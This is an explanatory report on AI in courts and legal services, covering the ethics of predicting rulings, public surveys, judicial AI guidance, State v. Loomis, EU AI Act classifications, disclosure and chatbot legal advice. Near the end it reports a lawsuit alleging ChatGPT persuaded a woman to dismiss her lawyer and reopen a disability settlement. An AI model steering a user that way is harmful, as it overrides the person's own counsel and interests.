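The 2019 prison-term paper started a debate about whether such research should be published. Leins and colleagues found no sign of an ethical review. They objected that the dataset removed defendants' first names but kept surnames and places, which might make people identifiable, and that it could preserve convictions that courts later overturned. They asked how much weight a judge should give such a model, and suggested that perhaps nobody should use an algorithm for decisions about liberty. They recommended that researchers publish a statement about how they built each dataset, and perhaps a risk assessment with each model, but did not propose a general ban. They doubted that the field's professional association could act as an ethical gatekeeper.

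Tsarapatsanis and Aletras (2021), in *On the Ethical Limits of Natural Language Processing on Legal Text*, defend the research. They presume in favour of academic freedom, so critics must show a real and significant probability of harm. The judgments were already public, and countries disagree about how much privacy the people named in them should have. They also warn against "moralism", meaning moral demands on researchers that go well beyond obeying the law and not harming others. Both had worked on an influential 2016 study that predicted rulings of the European Court of Human Rights, so they had a stake in the answer.

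Their case depended partly on the danger being small. They saw no evidence that Chinese authorities intended to let such a system decide cases, though they admitted that they were not experts on China. Courts in several countries now use software that recommends, warns or drafts, so misuse is no longer just theoretical. By their own reasoning, this strengthens the case for restricting the use of such models. It does less to justify stopping the research, because the same methods can reveal problems in the courts, such as the regional differences in sentencing that Wang and colleagues found. In 2019, France instead banned "judge analytics", the algorithmic analysis of how judges decide, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. Such a ban prevents crude rankings of judges, but it also makes evidence of bias harder to find.

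Many researchers take a middle position. Santosh and colleagues study prediction systems to scrutinise them and do not advocate using them in practice. Niklaus and colleagues would allow them only as aids to human experts, with notices about their limits. Kapoor and colleagues would not let them make decisions or give a decision-maker final recommendations. Valvoda and colleagues want datasets of lawyers' arguments, so that software could help a lawyer test a case instead of imitating a judge.

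### What does the public accept?

People surveyed are more reluctant about machine judges than about AI in general, although their answers depend on the question. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports a 2018 Pew survey of the US public in which 42 per cent found it acceptable to use risk scores for people up for parole and 56 per cent did not. It also describes a 2024 US study by Kim and Peng, in which people generally preferred human judges to AI judges and saw AI judges as riskier. Members of racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than members of the majority did. AI judges also received slightly more social approval in cases that depended on fairness.

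The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 488 people in Germany in June 2025, with quotas for age, sex and education. Participants read a story in which a landlord and a tenant each ask a chatbot for legal advice, fail to agree and go to court, where another AI tool settles the dispute without a human judge. They then rated, from 1 to 5, whether the benefits of each use outweighed the risks. The average was 3.29 for advice and 3.28 for settling the dispute, both slightly on the favourable side of the midpoint.

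Participants mentioned AI errors more often than any other risk for both uses. The lack of a human element came second for settling the dispute and third for advice. People who thought AI recommendations were fair were more favourable to both uses. Participants' opinions of the German legal system and experiences of discrimination made no significant difference, so this survey doesn't support the idea that people turn to AI because courts have treated them badly.

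The result does not mean that Germans would accept a machine's verdict in a criminal trial, because the dispute was over a tenancy and the software's solution might have been either a recommendation or a binding decision. In an earlier German survey that Kieslich and colleagues cite, people rated deciding legal cases as a high-risk use of AI with little benefit to society.

The public may care more about keeping a person involved than about the quality of the software. Crootof cites an experiment by Martin and Waldman in which people saw automated decisions as less legitimate unless there was human oversight or people were notified. That should worry anyone who relies on public approval, because a human who approves every output could reassure people without protecting them.

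### A tenant, a clerk and a judge

Participants in the German survey rated AI advice and AI adjudication almost equally, but the objections in principle apply very differently to the two. A tenant who uses a forecast to decide whether to accept an offer does not owe anyone legal reasons. Bex and Prakken agree that forecasts can help people decide whether to sue or settle, even when the forecasts are imperfect or ignore the merits. But Claudia's allergy is more of a problem for a tenant with one case than for a company with many lawsuits, which can rely on averages. Prakken thinks forecasts may help litigants where a stable set of facts decides the outcome, there is enough data, and the system can hold a dialogue with the user. The lawmaking objection applies to the tenant only indirectly, because courts get fewer chances to change the law if pessimistic forecasts discourage people from bringing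 unusual claims.

A clerk who checks whether a debt claim was filed in time is in much the same position as the doctor. The clerk and the software perform the same task, and both can be checked against the file. Prakken cites a Dutch study of Tessec, a rule-based system that helped officials decide welfare claims. Errors appeared in 34 of 50 cases before its introduction and 18 of 50 afterwards, although this comparison cannot rule out other causes. Lock-in is a real but manageable risk here, since someone has to update the rules. The right to a hearing becomes important when the clerk's check is the last one before a default judgment, because the defendant has not spoken and the clerk may be the only person who reads the file.

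The objections to a judge using such a system depend on the task. A tool that finds precedents or misquoted evidence raises few of them, as long as the judge reads what it finds. A draft opinion raises the question of whose reasons it contains. A forecast of the judge's own decision is open to all three objections. Its only use that seems defensible is as a second look, and only if nobody counts how often the judge disagrees with it.

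## What do laws and court rules allow, and do the rules address the risks?

Courts and lawmakers in very different legal systems have adopted much the same rule, that AI may assist judges but a human must decide. This rule answers the objection to replacing judges, but it does much less about inaccurate outputs, deference to AI and unfairness, because it relies on a busy person to notice them. Lawmakers agree far less on how to regulate the chatbots and forecasts that lay people use.

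### "AI assists, the human decides"

Pakistan's Supreme Court adopted this formula in an April 2025 judgment, which Dawn's *AI platforms such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek can enhance judicial efficiency* (2025) quotes. Judges may use AI for legal research, drafting and support in reaching decisions, but it "is not, and must never become, a substitute for judicial decision-making". The court recommended that two national bodies write guidelines to set the boundary between support and substitution. The boundary matters in Pakistan because some judges there asked JudgeGPT how to decide a case and could have called this decision support.

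China's Supreme People's Court took the same position in a December 2022 opinion, which says that AI may not decide a case in place of a judge, however far the technology advances. AI outputs are for reference only, judges bear responsibility for the judgment, and users may stop using a tool at any time. But the opinion encourages software that warns of unusual judgments, and judges are less free to ignore those warnings.

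On 9 October 2026, the judiciary of England and Wales published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which says AI will "support but not replace judicial decision-making". Scottish Legal News reports that AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reports that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every output and remains fully accountable. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have no access to the web. A steering group led by Sir Colin Birss, the judge responsible for AI, examines the legal, ethical and security issues before any new tool or use goes ahead, so the judiciary oversees its own use of AI.

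US federal courts have only interim guidance, which their Administrative Office issued in July 2025. The office's director, Robert Conrad, described it to Senator Grassley that October, after the two withdrawn rulings. The guidance lets judges and staff use and experiment with AI but cautions them against delegating core functions such as deciding cases. It also says they should check the output and consider whether to disclose that they used AI, and each court may write its own policy. Some state courts have gone further. New York's interim policy covers every judge and employee and any device they use for court work, including their own, according to *New York State Courts Announce Interim Policy for AI Use* (Getman, 2025).

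Attempts to turn such guidance into formal federal rules have stalled. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes concerns about the burden on litigators and how to define AI, and reports that officials are moving towards shelving the project. The best-known draft, Evidence Rule 707, would hold machine-generated evidence to the reliability standard for expert testimony when a party offers it without an expert. Even if adopted, the rule would govern what parties submit, not what judges use in their own offices.

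### A secret score at sentencing

The leading US ruling on risk scores is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two lesser charges arising from a drive-by shooting. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS risk score when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that the tool's formula was secret, but the Supreme Court upheld the sentence.

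It also ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that the judge must give other reasons that are enough on their own to support the sentence. Any report containing a score must warn the judge that the company keeps the weights secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had questioned its treatment of minority defendants.

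These conditions give a defendant more than most later guidance does, since the score and the warnings appear in a report that both sides can read. But a warning that a score may be unreliable doesn't help a judge work out which scores to discount. The conditions are also hard to reconcile with one use that the court approved, helping to divert low-risk offenders from prison, because deciding whether to divert someone who would otherwise go to prison means deciding whether they go.

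### Which court tools count as high-risk in the EU?

The EU's AI Act regulates both the companies that supply court software and the courts that use it. Its list of "high-risk" systems, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, includes those intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to the facts. It also includes tools that law enforcement bodies use to assess the risk of reoffending. This probably covers prison tools such as Catalonia's RisCanvi, because the Act's definition of law enforcement includes carrying out criminal penalties. Lawmakers included court tools because of the risks of bias, error and opacity, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 61*.

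A high-risk system is legal, but its supplier must manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, test its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. That last duty includes helping users stay aware of automation bias. A supplier can claim an exemption for a system that does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves work that a person has already finished;
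- detects departures from earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's completed assessment unless there is proper human review;
- prepares material for an assessment.

A system that profiles people cannot qualify.

The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the categories apply. A supplier cannot avoid the high-risk category simply by requiring a human to review the output. The table gives some of the Commission's examples.

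| What the tool does | Status in the draft |
|---|---|
| Drafts judgments, including in small claims | High-risk |
| Picks precedents from the facts and suggests how they apply | High-risk |
| Recommends whether a claim is admissible, with staff review | High-risk |
| Checks a finished draft for facts the judge has not addressed | Exempt |
| Improves the style of a finished judgment | Exempt |
| Transcribes hearings | Not covered |
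| Builds a chronology from the evidence without evaluating it | Not covered |

The guidelines also leave out tools for parties and their lawyers, so the Act would not treat JusticeBot or MyOpenCourt as high-risk court systems. A tool like the Default Assistant in Los Angeles would probably be high-risk, because it assesses whether a claim meets legal conditions. For out-of-court disputes, the high-risk category depends on whether the outcome has legal effect, so it covers software that helps an arbitrator reach a binding award but not software that helps a mediator propose a voluntary settlement.

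Some of these distinctions are less sensible than others. A chronology that omits one message could mislead a judge as badly as a poor draft, and the judge is less likely to notice the omission. In England the chronology tool would at least need the judiciary's approval. But the exemption for detecting departures from earlier decisions could suit a forecast that a judge uses only to double-check a decision.

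None of these duties applies to court tools yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, one reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A supplier that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, was ready.

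Suppliers of court tools will generally assess their own compliance. National authorities can investigate them, but may not interfere with courts acting in their judicial capacity.

### What does "the human decides" require in practice?

The formula works well when the judge decides before seeing any output. Birss described such a use in April 2026, according to New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026). The judge writes the judgment as usual, and the software then suggests changes to make the parties anonymous. The judge can see each suggestion and accept or reject it, and the suggestions don't affect the result of the case.

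A summary of evidence is harder to verify. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) lists summarising as a potentially useful task for AI, but judges must always read the underlying documents. This rule is sound, but it removes much of the time saving that makes summaries attractive. In a court as hurried as the one in Los Angeles, where staff have about four seconds for each page of a debt file, they could not follow the English rule unless the court hired more people.

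When a system's output is a prediction, a requirement to "review, verify and approve" it can only mean that the judge must consider it, because a judge can check the inputs to the prediction but not the prediction itself.

The formula protects a judge's power to depart from the software, but it does not give judges the skill to do so well, and most bail judges in Angelova's study lacked that skill. A rule could do more to limit deference by requiring judges to reach a provisional decision before they see the software's output, or by requiring the software to link to its sources.

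The formula protects least against unfairness, because a judge reviews one case at a time. Suppose a drafting tool proposes sentences one month longer for one group of defendants, for an offence that usually carries 6 to 12 months. Each draft falls within the range, and a careful judge could properly sign it. Across 500 defendants in that group, the tool adds nearly 42 years of prison. Only someone who compares many outputs can find this, so a court has to test for it before buying the tool and again while judges use it.

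The EU Act's requirements for training data address this risk more directly than a promise of human review does. Before first using a high-risk system, public bodies will also have to assess its likely effect on people's fundamental rights.

### Does anyone measure it?

There is very little public evidence on whether AI in the justice system helps the people who use it. Holli Sargeant of Cambridge University examined 45 AI tools in administrative, civil and family justice for the Nuffield Foundation, a British research charity, and found that only seven had any publicly available evaluation data (Jones, 2026, *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*). Suppliers and public bodies often made claims about speed or user satisfaction without publishing their methods. Sargeant found that evaluators were not measuring fairness, whether people understood what had happened, or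 whether they saw the process as legitimate.

Rose reports that the English judiciary did test such tools in pilots, which examined how reliable the outputs were and how much human checking they needed. But a person whose case depends on a tool cannot use an evaluation that the court service does not share.

Courts could measure how well human review works by placing known errors in practice files, as airports do when they test baggage screeners, and counting how many each reviewer catches. If reviewers caught 40 of 100 errors, the court would know that having a human check every output protects defendants much less than it seems to. The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, which could also help show whether users spend any time on an output before they accept it.

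### Are litigants told?

English judges generally don't have to disclose their use of AI to the parties. Under the 2025 guidance, they need not normally describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. If a judge suspects that a litigant without a lawyer has used a chatbot, the same guidance advises the judge to ask about it and about what checks the litigant made, but the litigant has no matching right to ask the judge.

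The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts in England and Wales, proposed in its interim report *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) that nobody should have to declare routine help with court documents, such as transcription or spell-checking. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) reports the final recommendations. Witnesses of fact should declare that AI has not generated or influenced the substance of their statements, and experts should give enough detail about their use of AI for the other side to test it. Lawyers need not declare anything, provided that a named lawyer takes responsibility for the document.

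The Council's reason is that a witness's evidence should be in the witness's own words, whereas a lawyer's argument can be judged on its merits whoever drafted it. Judgments are partly like both, because the losing party can test a judgment's argument but is also entitled to the judge's own reasons.

Opponents of disclosure point out that judges don't list what their clerks drafted, and that AI is now part of ordinary search engines and word processors. They argue that a notice on every judgment would soon mean nothing. Some losing parties might also appeal because the judge used AI, without identifying any mistake, and this could discourage judges from using helpful software.

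Supporters reply that people can't challenge something they don't know about. In the two withdrawn US rulings, the lawyers in each case found the errors. A tenant who knows that software summarised the evidence can check whether the summary mentions her best document.

The Council's distinction between routine and substantive help would meet most of the objections if courts applied it to judges. A judge would not disclose spell-checking or transcription, but would add a sentence to the judgment if software had summarised the evidence, proposed an outcome or drafted the reasons. This wouldn't prove that the judge had checked the output, but the parties would know where to look for errors.

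Once the EU's rules for high-risk systems apply, an organisation that uses one to help make decisions about individuals must tell them so. Anyone significantly affected by a decision will also have a right to an explanation of the system's role. Neither duty covers exempt tools, so a court would not have to tell a party that software had checked a draft judgment for gaps. Separate 2025 amendments on consumer disputes go further for out-of-court bodies, which must tell parties when they use automated means in decision-making and let them ask for a human to review the outcome.

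### Strict rules or flexible guidance

Supporters of binding law argue that guidance works only if the people it addresses choose to follow it. A defendant cannot enforce it, they say, and it places no duties on the company that built the tool. The EU Act requires the supplier to test a system before selling it, which a court with a small budget and no engineers could hardly do itself.

Critics say such laws ask too much and come too late. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendments allowed more time without fixing this. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and its rules for court tools will take effect more than six years later. The English judiciary, by contrast, issued its first AI guidance in December 2023 and had updated it twice by October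 2025.

Guidance also goes out of date. The October 2025 version describes public chatbots' legal analysis as unconvincing, but GPT-5 made no errors in Posner and Saran's car-accident test. Judges who notice that one passage is wrong may pay less attention to the rest, including the still-necessary warnings about invented cases.

Judicial independence is the best argument for letting courts regulate themselves. A ministry that could approve or withdraw judges' tools would gain influence over judges' work, and governments are often parties to the cases they decide. But this doesn't justify keeping test results private, because researchers can publish a tool's error rates for different groups without interfering in judges' decisions.

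Guidance and binding rules can also cover different things. Advice on which tasks suit a chatbot fits better in guidance, because it has to change with the technology. A binding rule could now set duties to publish test results and to tell the parties about substantive use of the software, because those duties don't depend on how good the software is.

### Software that gives legal advice

US states reserve the practice of law for licensed lawyers. The boundaries vary, but anyone can generally publish legal information, while applying the law to a particular person's situation may count as unauthorised practice. A website may explain how long landlords have to return a deposit. Telling a tenant that her landlord has broken the law and that she should sue is much closer to legal advice, and so is forecasting her chances. JusticeBot stays closer to information because it shows past cases and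 leaves users to judge whether they match their own.

Chatbot users don't observe the distinction between legal information and advice. Sargeant's review also analysed more than 3,800 questions that over 1,000 people had put to a legal tool built on GPT-4. About a third asked what to do, and 70 per cent gave no facts about the user's situation. A company that provided only information would have to refuse many users, and one that gave advice would often have to guess the facts.

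*Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reports that New York legislators were considering a stricter rule in March 2026. Their bill would ban generative AI tools from giving legal advice and allow lawsuits against the owners of chatbots that did. That month, an insurer sued OpenAI for unauthorised practice of law, alleging that ChatGPT had persuaded a woman to dismiss her lawyer and reopen a disability settlement.

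There is a real case for making companies liable for bad advice, which also imposes costs on the opposing party. One employment lawyer told Strom that claims by people without lawyers cost 10 to 15 per cent more to defend, because the litigants demand larger settlements and file more motions. The lawyer represents employers, however, and some of the extra cost may come from people pursuing claims they would once have had to abandon.

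A ban on automated legal advice would most harm people who have no other help. It might also affect the wrong tools most. The maker of a severance pay calculator is easy to sue because the calculator openly offers an answer about the user's own case, while a general chatbot can give the same advice in answer to a hypothetical question. A better rule would make companies responsible for testing what they advertise, as the Federal Trade Commission did in its settlement with DoNotPay.

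The law in England and Wales reserves certain legal work, such as conducting litigation for someone else, for authorised people, but it does not reserve legal advice. Rose (2026) reports in *Court allows successful LiPs to recover cost of AI legal research tool* that a High Court judge let litigants who had won without a lawyer recover the £1,488 cost of their subscription to an AI legal research tool.

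However, courts usually hold the user responsible when the software is wrong. According to a database that Strom cites, at least 24 self-represented litigants in the US had received monetary sanctions over AI use by March 2026, more than half of them since December 2025. The largest sanction was over $66,000, for a man who kept filing invented citations after apologising for them. The database's creator says many of those sanctioned were also vexatious litigants, so these cases don't represent ordinary users.

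The English guidance acknowledges that ordinary litigants rarely have the skills to verify what a chatbot tells them, yet under it judges should inform them that they are responsible for it. The Civil Justice Council has asked for guidance for these litigants "as a matter of urgency". Birss has suggested a strict page limit for setting out a case, which would reduce what judges have to read without anyone having to detect AI. It would also force litigants to choose their most important facts, which chatbots do badly when litigants never mention those facts.

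Since 2019, France has forbidden anyone to reuse the names of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. A French tool can still learn from the facts of past cases, but it could not use a judge's record as an input, as the US lawsuit model of Lera and colleagues does. The ban protects judges from personal pressure over their rulings. However, a lawyer who appears before the same judge every month can still learn that judge's habits, so the ban mostly withholds this information from people who go to court only once.
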